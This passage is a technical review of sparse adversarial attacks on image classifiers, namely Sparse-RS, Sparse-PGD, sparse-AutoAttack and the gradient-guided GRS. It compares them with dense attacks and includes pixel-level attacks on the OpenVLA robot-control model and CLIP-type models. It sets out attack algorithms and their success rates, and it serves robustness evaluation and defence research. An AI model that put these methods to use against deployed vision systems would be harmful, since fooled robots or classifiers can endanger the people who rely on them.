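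Dense adversarial training can collapse in the same way when the network resists the full-sized change but not a smaller one in the same direction. Zhong and colleagues checked for this by scaling the one-step changes to between 0% and 100% of their size. On the network just described, accuracy never fell below 69.1%. On two others, trained with larger budgets, it fell to 63.1% and 24.5%, but these networks classified only 70.2% and 32.5% of the unaltered images correctly. sAA fooled all three networks on every image, and the pixels it changed were mostly different from those the one-step attack changed. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the one-step attack picks poor locations. The scaling test doesn't fully establish this, because it only weakens each colour change, and other colours at the same pixels might still fool the network.

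Poor locations also make training unstable. If a small adjustment to the weights makes the attack choose other pixels, the network trains on quite different images, and the gradient for the weights jumps. Zhong and colleagues prove an upper bound on this jump that grows with the Euclidean distance between the old and new perturbations. Two perturbations of 20 pixels each can be up to 11 apart if they share no pixel, while two dense perturbations with ε = 8/255 can be at most 3.5 apart on an image of the same size. In their measurements, the loss was more sharply curved under sparse training than under any dense training they tried, even with k = 1.

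The sAT attack stops as soon as the network misclassifies the image. Without this early stopping, 20-step training also collapsed, so using 20 iterations isn't enough by itself to remove the problem.

Their remedy, Fast-LS-ℓ0, still uses a one-step attack. It adds random noise to the training images, includes the loss on clean images and replaces the hard labels with soft ones, which give some probability to the other classes. The soft labels come partly from the network's own earlier predictions. Soft labels mattered most in their tests. Used alone, they raised robust accuracy from 0.0% to 29.3%, while mixing clean and attacked images in the loss raised it to only 2.6%.

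| Training on CIFAR-10 | Attack steps | Time | Clean accuracy | Sparse-PGD | Sparse-RS | sAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sTRADES | 20 | 5 h 30 min | 89.8 | 81.7 | 61.8 | 61.7 |
| sTRADES with soft labels and noise | 20 | 5 h 22 min | 82.2 | 72.2 | 66.1 | 65.5 |
| Fast-LS-ℓ0 | 1 | 50 min | 82.5 | 67.2 | 65.4 | 63.0 |

Fast-LS-ℓ0 is slightly more robust than the original sTRADES and trains in less than a sixth of the time, but its clean accuracy is seven points lower. It also reduces gradient masking, as the gap in robust accuracy between Sparse-PGD and Sparse-RS falls from 20 points for sTRADES to less than 2. Sparse-PGD also breaks some Fast-LS-ℓ0 images that Sparse-RS misses, since robust accuracy under the combined attack, sAA, is 2.4 points lower than under Sparse-RS alone, compared with 0.1 for sTRADES. A network can therefore be robust to sparse changes without having gradients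 that mislead an attacker.

### Sparse-RS and sparse-AutoAttack

Sparse-RS starts with k random pixels and sets each of their colour channels at random to 0 or 1, so every changed pixel has one of eight extreme colours. It then repeats three steps:

1. Choose q of the changed pixels at random and restore their original colours.
2. Choose q other pixels at random and give them random extreme colours.
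3. Run the model. Keep the new image if the loss has improved, and otherwise go back to the previous one.

The number q starts as a set fraction of k, for example 80%, and shrinks during the run, so the search explores with large swaps at first and refines the result with single swaps at the end. Every candidate changes exactly k pixels, so the search needs no projection or rounding.

This simple method did better than PGD₀ in tests by Croce and colleagues. With 50 changed pixels on ImageNet, Sparse-RS made a ResNet-50 misclassify 95.8% of 500 images, compared with 81.2% for PGD₀. With 150 pixels on a VGG network, it succeeded on every image that the network had classified correctly, with a median of 25 queries. Evidently, so many 150-pixel changes fool an ordinary network that a random search soon finds one.

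In *SegPAR*, Song, Go and colleagues (2026) report that a black-box attack also remains competitive with white-box sparse attacks against networks that assign a class to every pixel of an image. The attack trains an agent by reinforcement learning to choose which pixels to change, using only the predicted classes.

Sparse-RS isn't always the best choice, though. It needs many queries even when a gradient would show which pixels to change, and on some CIFAR-10 networks Sparse-PGD leaves about half as many images unbroken as Sparse-RS does. Since nobody knows in advance which attack suits a network, Zhong and Liu combined them in sparse-AutoAttack (sAA), modelled on AutoAttack, a standard combination of dense attacks. sAA runs the unprojected version of Sparse-PGD, then the projected version, then Sparse-RS, with 10,000 iterations each. Once one attack breaks an image, the later ones skip it.

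The combination can't do worse than its strongest member, but it is slow on robust networks, where few images drop out early. On the sTRADES network, sAA took 148 minutes for 1,000 images, about as long as its three members together. Its result is still only an upper limit, as the patch attacks on ImageNet-100 showed.

### Why keeping only improvements helps

Sparse-RS works without gradients because it never gives up a good change for a worse one. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026), a preprint about a new sparse attack, uses a simple model to estimate how much this rule helps. In the model, an image has N pixels, of which γ are helpful, and each helpful pixel lowers the margin by the same amount. The attack always changes k pixels and succeeds once r of them are helpful.

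Suppose j of the changed pixels are helpful so far. A random swap of one pixel improves the margin only if it drops an unhelpful pixel and adds a helpful one, which has probability

(k − j)/k · (γ − j)/(N − k)

With N = 1,024, k = 20, γ = 50 and r = 10, a mask with no helpful pixels has a 50/1,004 chance of gaining one at each step, so the first improvement takes about 20 steps on average. The tenth takes about 45, because fewer helpful pixels remain outside the mask and some swaps would remove one already in it. All ten improvements take about 300 steps on average.

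An attack that accepts every step, with gradients that contain no information about the helpful pixels, can't build on earlier progress. The probability that any particular mask contains at least ten helpful pixels is at most

C(20, 10) · (50/1,024)¹⁰ ≈ 1.4 × 10⁻⁸

This allows at most one success in about 7 × 10⁷ steps.

Croce and colleagues had derived the same kind of sum for Sparse-RS on a linear model with binary inputs. By their formula, an attacker needs about 850 queries to find any 20 of the 100 most useful inputs out of 1,024.

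The comparison between 300 and 70 million steps is an extreme case. Sparse-PGD accepts every step, but it keeps a running score for each pixel, and on most networks its gradients contain some information. The model also assumes that the effects of pixels add up. The preprint supports this by showing that the effect of a swap correlates at 0.95 or more with the separate effects of adding one pixel and dropping the other. That doesn't test whether two added pixels help each other, as in the earlier ReLU example where neither pixel works alone.

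### Telling the failures apart

When a sparse attack fails on an image where another attack succeeds, the cause can be the relaxation, the rounding, the search or the gradients.

| Failure | What goes wrong | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Relaxation gap | The relaxed mask reaches a loss that no real choice of k locations can reach | Compare it with exhaustive search on a small problem |
| Rounding loss | A good choice of k locations exists, but keeping the k largest entries misses it | Draw several binary masks from the relaxed one and try each |
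| Local optimum | The gradients are accurate, but no small step leads to a better mask | Restart, take longer steps or run another gradient attack |
| Gradient masking | The gradients wrongly predict the effect of changing a pixel | Compare predicted effects with true ones |

PGD₀ probably fails on the network it trained because it gets stuck in a local optimum, since Sparse-PGD finds successful changes using the same kind of gradient. A relaxation gap and rounding loss affect attacks that run the model on fractional masks. They can't explain why Sparse-PGD fails on the sAT network, because every image Sparse-PGD tests has at most k changed pixels.

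A success by Sparse-RS doesn't prove gradient masking. Sparse-RS can swap 16 pixels at once, which may also let it escape a local optimum where the gradients are accurate. The test for masking therefore has to directly compare the effects predicted from the gradient with the true effects.

### The error of a first-order prediction

Let g be the gradient of the margin at one pixel and v the change to that pixel, with one entry for each of its C channels. The gradient predicts that the margin will change by

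g · v = Σ_c g_c v_c

This is exact if the margin is linear. Otherwise the slope changes along the way. Suppose that moving the pixel by a distance d changes its gradient by at most λd, so λ measures curvature. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* derives a limit on the error in three steps:

1. After a fraction t of the change, the pixel has moved by t‖v‖₂, so the gradient differs from g by at most λt‖v‖₂.
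2. The slope along the path therefore differs from its predicted value by at most λt‖v‖₂².
3. Averaging t over the whole path gives ½, so the total error is at most λ‖v‖₂²/2. No channel can change by more than 1, so ‖v‖₂² is at most C.

The result is

|true change − predicted change| ≤ λC/2

For a colour pixel, the limit is 1.5λ. A dense attack stays much closer to its starting point. Moving all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 2/255 gives a step with a squared length of 0.19, whereas completely changing one colour pixel can give a squared length of 3. A dense attack also computes a new gradient after each small step, before the error can grow.

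A grey-scale example shows how this can reverse a ranking. Pixels A and B both start at 0. Raising A to a changes the margin by −2a + 3a², and raising B to b changes it by −0.5b. Judging by the gradient, turning A white should lower the margin by 2 and turning B white should lower it by 0.5. But turning A white (a = 1) raises the margin by 1. The error is 3, which equals the limit for λ = 6 and C = 1. Even the best value for A, a = 1/3, lowers the margin by only 0.33, compared with 0.5 for turning B white, so B is the better location.

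The bound guarantees that adding a pixel helps if the predicted drop is larger than λC/2. It guarantees the order of two pixels if their predicted drops differ by more than the sum of their error limits. In a linear model λ is zero, so sorting pixels by predicted drop always works. The preprint doesn't estimate λ for trained networks, and ReLU networks meet the smoothness condition only piecewise. The bound explains how the gradient can pick the wrong pixels, but measurements are needed to find out how often this happens.

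### Predicted and true effects on trained networks

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* compares the true change in the margin from adding a pixel with the predicted change, on 12 CIFAR-10 networks and five ImageNet networks. For each network, a gradient-guided trial search ran on separate test images and paused before steps 100 and 1,000. At each pause, every unused pixel was tried, one at a time and in the extreme colour that the gradient favoured, on 64 images that the search hadn't broken yet.

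Before step 1,000, the correlation between the two was:

| Networks | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Nine CIFAR-10 networks with dense adversarial training | 0.10 to 0.28 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | −0.09 |
| CIFAR-10, sTRADES | −0.13 |
| CIFAR-10, sAT | −0.29 |
| Five ImageNet networks | −0.21 to 0.04 |

A correlation of 1 would mean that the predictions were perfect up to scale, and 0 that they were useless. On sAT and sTRADES, pixels with a larger predicted benefit tended to have a smaller true benefit. This is direct evidence of gradient masking. It also explains why Sparse-PGD fails on so many images when attacking these networks, since it chooses pixels using a partly reversed ranking.

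Even a weak correlation can be useful if the top-ranked pixels are good choices. The next table shows the average effect of adding one of the 0.1% of pixels with the highest predicted benefit (about one pixel on CIFAR-10 and about 50 on ImageNet). A negative number means the margin fell, which is what the attacker wants. The networks are named after the researchers who trained them.

| Network | Predicted change | True change |
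|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Gowal, ℓ∞ training | −0.461 | −0.072 |
| CIFAR-10, Sehwag, ℓ2 training | −0.564 | −0.110 |
| ImageNet, Salman ResNet-18, ℓ∞ training | −0.074 | +0.020 |
| ImageNet, Wong ResNet-50, ℓ∞ training | −0.079 | +0.053 |

On the two CIFAR-10 networks, the benefit was only about a sixth to a fifth as large as predicted. On the two ImageNet networks, the top-ranked pixels made the attack worse on average. The pixels with the steepest gradients on those networks also seem to have the most curvature.

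These figures probably make gradients look less useful than they are over a whole run. The sample contains only images that had survived hundreds of steps. By then the search had accepted many of the pixels that the gradient ranked correctly, so those still at the top tend to be the ones it overrates. The preprint's other measurements on the Salman ResNet-18 fit this explanation. The search accepted gradient-guided swaps 1.8 times as often as random ones before step 100, but only half as often before step 1,000. On sAT and sTRADES, however, gradient guidance was already worse than random choice before step 100.

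Gradients often predict the effect of removing a pixel better than the effect of adding one. On the four adversarially trained ImageNet networks, the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.63 to 0.65 for removal and 0.06 to 0.12 for addition. On CIFAR-10, the correlation for removal was at least 0.36 on the five networks where Sparse-PGD beats Sparse-RS and at most 0.25 on the seven where Sparse-RS does better. An attacker could use this correlation to predict which attack will do better on a new network, though 12 networks is a small sample.

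The sign of the gradient also helps to choose colours on the nine networks with dense training. The colour it gave was the best of the eight extreme colours in 26% to 36% of cases, compared with 12.5% for a random guess. On sAT and sTRADES, it was no better than guessing.

### GRS: gradients propose, the loss decides

The attack in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, called Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS), keeps the swaps of Sparse-RS but uses gradients to suggest them. It starts with k random pixels and repeats these steps:

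1. For each unused pixel i, compute the largest predicted drop in the margin, Φ_i = Σ_c max(−g_ic · (1 − x_ic), g_ic · x_ic). For each pixel in use, compute how much it seems to contribute, κ_j = −Σ_c g_jc · v_jc.
2. Draw q unused pixels to add, favouring high Φ, and q used pixels to remove, favouring low κ.
3. Set every channel of the new pixels to 0 or 1, according to the sign of the gradient.
4. Run the model. Keep the new image only if the margin has fallen.

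Sorting locations by Φ solves the linear case exactly. In the example with pixels A and B, GRS would probably propose A first, but it would reject the swap because the margin would rise. Sparse-PGD doesn't check whether a swap raises the margin.

The draw in step 2 depends on a temperature T. GRS rescales the scores to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then gives each pixel a weight of exp(score/T). A pixel two standard deviations above the mean is 1.6 times as likely to be drawn as an average one at T = 4, and 7.4 times as likely at T = 1. A very high T makes all pixels about equally likely, as in Sparse-RS, and a T close to zero always picks the top-ranked pixels.

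GRS uses a temperature of T = 4 for adding pixels, because the ranking of pixels to add is unreliable, and T = 1 for removing them. On the three adversarially trained convolutional ImageNet networks, a few pixels have such extreme scores that even T = 2 would leave effectively one to three candidates out of 50,126. In trials on two ImageNet networks, lowering the temperature for additions from 4 to 1 raised the share of images the attack failed to break from 7.4% to 13.0% on one and from 7.8% to 11.0% on the other.

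A high temperature also limits the damage when the gradient is wrong. Suppose the scores follow a bell curve and the helpful pixels have scores one standard deviation below average. At T = 4, the preprint's bound then guarantees that GRS proposes a helpful pixel at least 75% as often as random choice. At T = 1, it guarantees only 22%.

GRS also keeps a list of pixels it has recently proposed and doesn't propose them again until it has accepted a swap or too few other pixels remain. The gradient stays the same after a rejection, so without the list the attack would keep testing the same few pixels.

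### How GRS compares with the other attacks

The tests used 1,000 or 2,000 images per network and 10,000 iterations for most attacks. The table shows robust accuracy in per cent for some of the networks. The Sparse-PGD results are again from the better of its two versions.

| Network | k | Sparse-PGD | Sparse-RS | sAA | GRS | σ-zero | PGD₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 5 | 8.7 | 6.8 | 5.7 | 6.0 | 26.7 | 23.5 |
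| CIFAR-10, Gowal, ℓ∞ | 20 | 9.4 | 7.2 | 6.3 | 4.6 | 23.3 | 23.7 |
| CIFAR-10, Sehwag, ℓ2 | 20 | 5.8 | 10.9 | 4.7 | 6.4 | 26.9 | 15.1 |
| CIFAR-10, sAT | 20 | 75.0 | 35.2 | 35.2 | 34.8 | 78.4 | 75.7 |
| CIFAR-10, sTRADES | 20 | 80.5 | 61.4 | 61.3 | 58.0 | 85.8 | 85.1 |
| ImageNet, ordinary ResNet-50 | 50 | 3.7 | 5.3 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 5.7 | 48.2 |
| ImageNet, Wong ResNet-50, ℓ∞ | 50 | 10.6 | 9.3 | 7.6 | 6.7 | 6.9 | 29.7 |
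| ImageNet, XCiT transformer, ℓ∞ | 50 | 30.5 | 40.3 | 28.4 | 26.4 | 37.2 | 55.1 |

Across the 18 main combinations of network and budget, GRS was significantly stronger than sAA on eight, about equal on nine and significantly weaker on one. The significantly weaker result was on the Sehwag network with ℓ2 training, where sAA broke 50 images that GRS missed and GRS broke 15 that sAA missed. GRS was also weaker on the ordinary ResNet-50 at k = 100, where it left 0.9% of the images unbroken, compared with 0.3% for sAA. On another ImageNet network at k = 20, Sparse-RS alone was slightly ahead of GRS. GRS also needs gradients, so it can't replace Sparse-RS when an attacker has no access to them.

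The comparison puts σ-zero at a disadvantage. It's a minimum-norm attack that counts changed channel values, and here it ran with its default settings and no budget, so it didn't exploit the fact that changing all three channels of a pixel still counts as changing one pixel. Even so, it did about as well as GRS on two of the five ImageNet networks.

If a forward pass through the network counts as one unit of work and a backward pass as two, each iteration of GRS or Sparse-PGD takes three units and each iteration of Sparse-RS takes one. sAA can therefore need up to seven units for every three that GRS needs. On CIFAR-10, GRS ran 3.7 to 5 times faster than the three members of sAA, but each member processed all the images in that test, whereas sAA skips the ones it has already broken. On networks where the first attack breaks most images, GRS's advantage in practice must be much smaller.

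GRS also shows that sAA had overestimated the robustness of several networks. Counting an image as broken if either attack breaks it lowers robust accuracy from 61.3% to 56.3% for sTRADES and from 28.4% to 23.4% for the ImageNet transformer.

All of these results come from a preprint by the developers of GRS, who promise to release the code later. They chose the settings on separate images and ran the rival attacks' official code, which are both good signs. Most of the CIFAR-10 results for GRS use a single random seed. On ImageNet, results varied by about half a point or less across three seeds.

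### How much the gradient contributes

The developers also removed parts of GRS one at a time. Accepting every swap had by far the largest effect, raising the share of images on which the attack failed by 9.1 to 29.2 percentage points.

| Network | k | GRS | GRS accepting every swap | Sparse-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Gowal, ℓ∞ | 20 | 4.6 | 26.1 | 9.4 |
| CIFAR-10, Sehwag, ℓ2 | 20 | 6.4 | 24.4 | 5.8 |
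| CIFAR-10, sTRADES | 20 | 58.0 | 87.2 | 80.5 |
| ImageNet, Salman ResNet-18, ℓ∞ | 50 | 4.0 | 13.1 | 5.3 |

Sparse-PGD also accepts every step, yet it does much better than GRS does when its acceptance rule is removed. Sparse-PGD's running scores and restarts evidently make up for much of the missing rule. The ablation therefore shows how much GRS depends on rejecting bad swaps, but Sparse-PGD would gain less from rejecting them than the ablation suggests.

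The gradient's choice of locations mattered surprisingly little. The developers tested this on an earlier version of GRS that performs equally well on CIFAR-10. Choosing pixels at random but taking the colours from the gradient weakened the attack, raising robust accuracy by 0.5 to 1.3 points on five networks, though on two of them the difference could be chance. Choosing only the colours at random raised it by 0.9 to 2.5 points. On the Sehwag network with ℓ2 training, for example, robust accuracy was 6.3% with the full method, 7.6% with random pixels, 8.8% with random colours and 12.2% with no gradient at all.

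GRS beat Sparse-RS by 3.4 points on the sTRADES network, even though the gradient was worse than chance at ranking pixels there and no better than chance at choosing colours. This result remains unexplained. The gradient was tested on single pixels late in a search, whereas GRS exchanges up to 16 pixels at once in its early steps. The gradient may be more informative about such groups, but nobody has measured this.

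## How sparse attacks compare with dense attacks

Most of the comparisons so far are between sparse attacks at the same k. Sparse and dense attacks share no such setting, and no formula converts k into ε.

We can compare sparse and dense budgets by the largest change each permits. A 32×32 colour image has 3,072 channel values. Twenty pixels contain 60 of them, and each can change by at most 1. If all 60 change by 1, the absolute changes add up to 60 (the ℓ1 size), and the Euclidean length (the ℓ2 size) is √60, or about 7.7. A dense change of 8/255 at every value has an ℓ1 size of about 96 and an ℓ2 size of √3,072 × 8/255, or about 1.7. The sparse change is therefore more than four times as large in ℓ2 size but more than a third smaller in ℓ1 size.

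The same arithmetic for the budgets that researchers most often use on CIFAR-10 gives these upper limits:

| Budget | Changed pixels | Change to one channel value | ℓ1 size | ℓ2 size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 pixels, any colours | 20 | 1 | 60 | 7.7 |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 1,024 | 0.03 | 96 | 1.7 |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | 1,024 | 0.5 | 28 | 0.5 |
| ℓ1, 12 | 1,024 | 1 | 12 | 3.5 |

The figures for 20 pixels hold only if every channel starts at 0 or 1. If the pixels start at mid-grey, each value can change by at most 0.5, and the two sizes drop to 30 and 3.9.

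These budgets overlap very little. A 20-pixel change that also stays within 8/255 has an ℓ2 length of at most 0.24. A proof that no ℓ∞ attack succeeds would rule out all 20-pixel attacks only if ε were 1, which would let the attacker replace the whole image. A proof for 20 pixels does not cover changes to 21 or more. Calling one kind of attack stronger therefore means little without specifying both budgets and how the network was trained.

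### Densely trained networks under sparse attack

Zhong and Liu ran sparse-AutoAttack (sAA) with the three budgets in the table above on ten CIFAR-10 networks that other researchers had trained against ℓ∞, ℓ2 or ℓ1 attacks. Each network below is named after the first researcher on the team that developed its training method. All figures are accuracies in per cent.

| Training | Network | Clean | sAA, k = 10 | sAA, k = 15 | sAA, k = 20 |
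|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | ResNet-18 | 93.9 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ℓ∞ | Gowal, ResNet-18 | 87.4 | 23.2 | 11.3 | 5.3 |
| | Sehwag, ResNet-18 | 84.6 | 25.0 | 13.0 | 6.7 |
| | Cui, WideResNet | 92.2 | 23.7 | 12.1 | 6.1 |
| | Wang, WideResNet | 92.4 | 22.6 | 11.6 | 5.9 |
| ℓ2 | Rade, ResNet-18 | 90.6 | 34.5 | 16.6 | 7.2 |
| | Sehwag, ResNet-18 | 89.8 | 30.6 | 13.8 | 4.9 |
| | Wang, WideResNet | 95.2 | 43.1 | 22.1 | 10.2 |
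| | Rebuffi, WideResNet | 91.8 | 43.8 | 25.5 | 14.1 |
| ℓ1 | Croce, ResNet-18 | 80.7 | 45.9 | 29.0 | 16.9 |
| | Jiang, ResNet-18 | 76.2 | 43.2 | 28.0 | 16.8 |

RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust networks, lists much higher accuracy for the densely trained models under AutoAttack, the dense counterpart of sAA. The four ℓ∞-trained networks keep roughly 55% to 68% at 8/255, and the four ℓ2-trained networks keep roughly 74% to 84% at an ℓ2 perturbation norm of 0.5. With 20 changed pixels, none of the eight keeps more than 14.1%.

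Among the ℓ∞-trained networks, those with better dense robustness were also no more robust to sparse attacks than the others. The two WideResNets are around ten points ahead of the two ResNet-18s on the leaderboard, but at k = 20 all four are between 5.3% and 6.7%. The leaderboard ranking is therefore no help in choosing among these four for use against sparse attacks.

Training against dense attacks still gives some protection against sparse ones. At k = 10, sAA fools the ordinary network on nearly every image, while the ℓ∞-trained networks still classify about a quarter correctly. Testing only at k = 20 hides most of this benefit because all the accuracies there are close to zero.

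ℓ1 training helps most at k = 20, where both networks keep about 17%. At k = 10 the advantage has almost disappeared, and the ℓ2-trained network by Rebuffi and colleagues does slightly better than one of the two ℓ1-trained ones. The comparison isn't clean, since the networks differ in size and some developers used generated images as extra training data. The ℓ1-trained networks also have the lowest clean accuracy. Training directly on sparse attacks works far better than any of these methods, as the 61.7% for sTRADES at k = 20 showed.

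### Why robustness to one budget does not carry over

A linear model shows why a network can resist one attack and fail against the other. Suppose the margin has one weight w for each of the 3,072 channel values, and every value can move by a full 1 in the harmful direction. The dense attack moves all of them by ε, so it lowers the margin by

ε · Σ|w|

The sparse attack lowers it by the sum of |w| over the 20 pixels with the largest totals. Take two models that both start with a margin of 0.8:

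| Weights | Drop under the dense attack, 8/255 | Drop with 20 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| All 3,072 equal to 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| 60 on 20 pixels equal to 0.1, the rest 0.001 | 0.28 | 6.00 |

Changing three pixels is enough to make the model with concentrated weights fail, although it easily withstands the dense attack. The model with equal weights shows the opposite pattern, failing only under the dense attack.

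Training a linear model against a dense attack amounts to penalising Σ|w|. This lowers the sum but tends to give a few pixels large weights. Training against an ℓ2 attack instead penalises the Euclidean length of the weights, which discourages large individual weights more strongly. The ℓ1 budget of 12 is the closest to a sparse budget, since the best attack on a linear model may fully change all three channels of just four pixels.

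This matches the rough order in the table, where ℓ∞ training usually gives the least protection and ℓ1 training the most at k = 20. But it can't be the full explanation, because ℓ∞ training clearly improved sparse robustness at k = 10, and the linear model gives no general reason to expect that. Deep networks may also learn features that are harder to disturb with any kind of perturbation.

In a deep network, the size of the change also matters. Training with ε = 8/255 makes the network's predictions stable close to the training images, but changing a channel from black to white moves it about 32 times as far as any change used in training. The ℓ2 budget of 0.5 is also too small to cover such changes, since turning a single mid-grey pixel white has an ℓ2 length of 0.87, and turning a black one white has a length of 1.73.

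Zhong and Liu's tables cover densely trained networks under sparse attack, but not sparsely trained networks under dense attack. The linear model suggests that sparse training would still leave networks vulnerable to dense attacks, because many small weights can add up to a large total.

### The same limit on every pixel

The comparison is much simpler if both attacks have the same limit on the change to each channel. The dense attack can then make every change that the sparse attack can, so a perfect dense attack can never do worse than a sparse one. Experiments still have to measure how much an attacker loses by leaving most of the image unchanged.

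Zhong and Liu tested this with what they call adversarial watermarks, on an ordinary ResNet-34 for ImageNet-100 with a clean accuracy of 83.0%. One watermark is a circle of 208 pixels in an 18×18 square, which covers 0.4% of the image. The other is a letter "A" of 1,747 pixels in a 60×60 square, which covers 3.5%. The shape is fixed, while the attack optimises its position and the values inside it. Robust accuracies in per cent were:

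| Limit per channel | Circle, Sparse-RS | Circle, projected Sparse-PGD | Circle, sAA | Letter, Sparse-RS | Letter, projected Sparse-PGD | Letter, sAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 59.0 | 47.2 | 44.2 | 14.2 | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| 16/255 | 44.6 | 25.4 | 24.0 | 12.8 | 2.6 | 0.8 |
| 32/255 | 32.4 | 16.6 | 15.6 | 9.2 | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| 64/255 | 26.4 | 9.0 | 8.8 | 5.8 | 2.2 | 0.6 |

At 8/255, the letter already fools the network on almost every image. A dense attack with the same limit could improve on it by at most two points, so leaving 96.5% of the image unchanged weakens the attack very little here. Restricting the attack to the small circle weakens it much more. It changes about half of the correct predictions at 8/255 and needs 64/255 to bring accuracy below 10%.

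The table also includes a few large changes and many small ones with nearly the same maximum ℓ1 size: the circle at 64/255 (about 157) and the letter at 8/255 (about 164). Under sAA, the circle leaves 8.8% robust accuracy and the letter 2.0%. Spreading the change over eight times as many pixels was somewhat more effective, although the shapes differ in other ways too. Similarly, Shirian and colleagues' capped ℓ1 attacks usually kept most of their success when many small changes replaced a few large ones.

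The network had only ordinary training, so small changes fool it easily. A watermark limited to 8/255 should be much less effective against a network adversarially trained with the same ℓ∞ limit, which has already trained against changes of that size.

### Patches chosen by attention in robot control

The watermark tests have no dense attack to compare with. In *ADVLA*, Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2025) ran sparse and dense attacks under the same limit against OpenVLA, a model that controls a robot arm from camera images and written instructions. They used LIBERO, a simulated benchmark, with four groups of ten tasks and 50 attempts per task.

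The attack runs PGD on each camera image. The image encoder's features are converted into the form the language model receives, and the loss measures how far these converted features have moved from those of the original image. The attacker needs only two parts of the model, the image encoder and the layer that converts its features.

The full-image version may change every pixel. The sparse version uses attention, the weights by which a transformer decides how strongly each patch influences the others. It ranks the patches in a 16×16 grid by these weights and applies gradient steps only to the top 10%, about 25 patches. Zhang and colleagues report these average failure rates for the robot's tasks:

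| Limit per channel | Random noise | PGD on the full image | PGD on the top 10% of patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 24.3% | 39.2% | 39.1% |
| 4/255 | 25.2% | 90.7% | 91.4% |
| 8/255 | 23.9% | 100% | 100% |

Without any attack, the robot failed in 23.5% of attempts. The attack takes one PGD step for each 1/255 of the limit, so the attack in the middle row takes four steps. With six steps, both versions reached 100% at 4/255.

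On these figures, an attack that changes only 10% of the patches works at least as well as one that changes them all. One plausible reason is that the encoder's attention layers mix information between patches, so changing 25 of them also affects the features of the others.

The published algorithm adds random noise to the whole image at the start and then masks only the gradient, so the noise outside the chosen patches would stay. If the code works the same way, the attack isn't strictly sparse. The noise alone did little harm, so it probably doesn't explain the attack's success.

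A third version of the attack multiplies the gradient by the attention weights but then uses only the sign of the result. Multiplying by a positive number doesn't change a sign, so this version should work almost exactly like the full-image attack. (Enlarging the attention map to the image's size can create a few negative weights, but probably not many.) Yet its reported failure rate at 2/255 is 47.4%, eight points higher than the full-image attack's. Some reported rates, such as 98.5% for one group of tasks, are also impossible with exactly 500 attempts. Small differences between the versions therefore deserve little weight.

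The locations come directly from the attention map, so the attack optimises only the values. Zhang and colleagues didn't test randomly chosen patches, so we can't tell from their results whether attention picks good locations or whether any 25 patches would have worked.

### A fixed X on vision-language models

*XSPA* (Hu, Han and colleagues, 2026) fixes the locations in advance. The attack changes only the pixels on two thin diagonal lines that form an X, about 1.76% of a 224×224 image. It optimises their values over 200 iterations of gradient steps with momentum, and limits how much each channel can change.

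The targets include four models of the CLIP type, which classify an image by comparing it with written descriptions. On 300 everyday photographs from the COCO collection, their accuracy changed as follows:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under the X attack |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | 97% | 30.0% |
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 93% | 40.7% |
| EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 98% | 60.3% |
| Meta-CLIP ViT-L/14 | 98% | 60.7% |

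When Hu and colleagues raised the limit on the size of the changes, the success rate on OpenCLIP rose from 23% to 70%. An attack on the same few pixels can therefore be weak or strong, depending on that limit.

The loss penalises large changes and abrupt jumps along the lines. Surprisingly, removing either penalty weakened the attack, to 59.3% without the penalty on large changes and 55.7% without the penalty on jumps. Hu and colleagues think the penalties stabilise the optimisation.

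Hu and colleagues compared the X-shaped perturbation with three attacks that alter the lighting or add shadows, and it lowered accuracy the most on all four models. But they acknowledge that those attacks work under quite different limits. None of the three is a dense attack with the same limit per channel. They also did not test another shape or random pixels.

The three experiments with limited changes differ in how they set the locations:

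| Attack | Share of the image | Locations | Dense baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse-PGD watermarks | 0.4% or 3.5% | Fixed shape, optimised position | None |
| ADVLA, top patches | 10% | Taken from attention | Full image, same limit |
| XSPA | 1.8% | Fixed X | None |

None of these attacks chooses individual pixels freely. They provide evidence that small changes in a small area can do a lot of damage, but little evidence about how well gradients find the best area.

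### Computing cost

A dense attack often needs only a few steps because it doesn't require choosing which pixels to change. The full-image attack on OpenVLA reached a 100% failure rate in six steps, while each attack in sAA takes up to 10,000. Robust networks take much longer to test under dense attacks too. Zhong and Liu designed sAA to use about as much computation as AutoAttack.

Computing times are hard to compare when one attack creates a reusable patch and another starts again for every image. Zhang and colleagues report 0.06 seconds per iteration for ADVLA and about 15 hours to create one patch with UADA, an older attack on the same kind of robot model, and describe this as a speed-up of several orders of magnitude. But the UADA patch works on every later frame without further optimization, while ADVLA takes 0.36 seconds per frame for six iterations. ADVLA has also used 15 hours after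 150,000 frames, which is 500 attempts if each lasts 300 frames. ADVLA is much faster for testing a few images, but not necessarily for a full evaluation.

### Transfer to other models

An attacker without access to the target's gradients can compute a change on another network and hope that it also fools the target. Zhong and Liu tested this with k = 20 on two ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, a VGG-11 and a ResNet-18. The success rates were:

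| Attack | VGG to VGG | VGG to ResNet | ResNet to ResNet | ResNet to VGG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse-RS | 53.9% | 28.4% | 33.0% | 37.4% |
| Sparse-PGD, projected | 58.0% | 43.9% | 50.8% | 48.0% |
| Sparse-PGD, unprojected | 64.9% | 40.0% | 52.7% | 56.7% |

Both versions of Sparse-PGD transferred better than Sparse-RS. A likely reason is that random search can exploit any accidental weakness of one network, whereas gradient steps may exploit features that both networks share.

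The absolute success rates are puzzling. In the main experiments, all three attacks fooled an ordinary ResNet-18 on every image at the same k, but here they succeed on only 33% to 53% of images when the source and target are both ResNet-18. Two of them even work better on the VGG network than on the ResNet used to create the changes. Zhong and Liu mention using steps three times longer than in the main experiments. Either the longer steps made the attacks much weaker, or other settings must have differed too. The ranking of the attacks may still hold, but these rates are a poor estimate of how often sparse attacks transfer.

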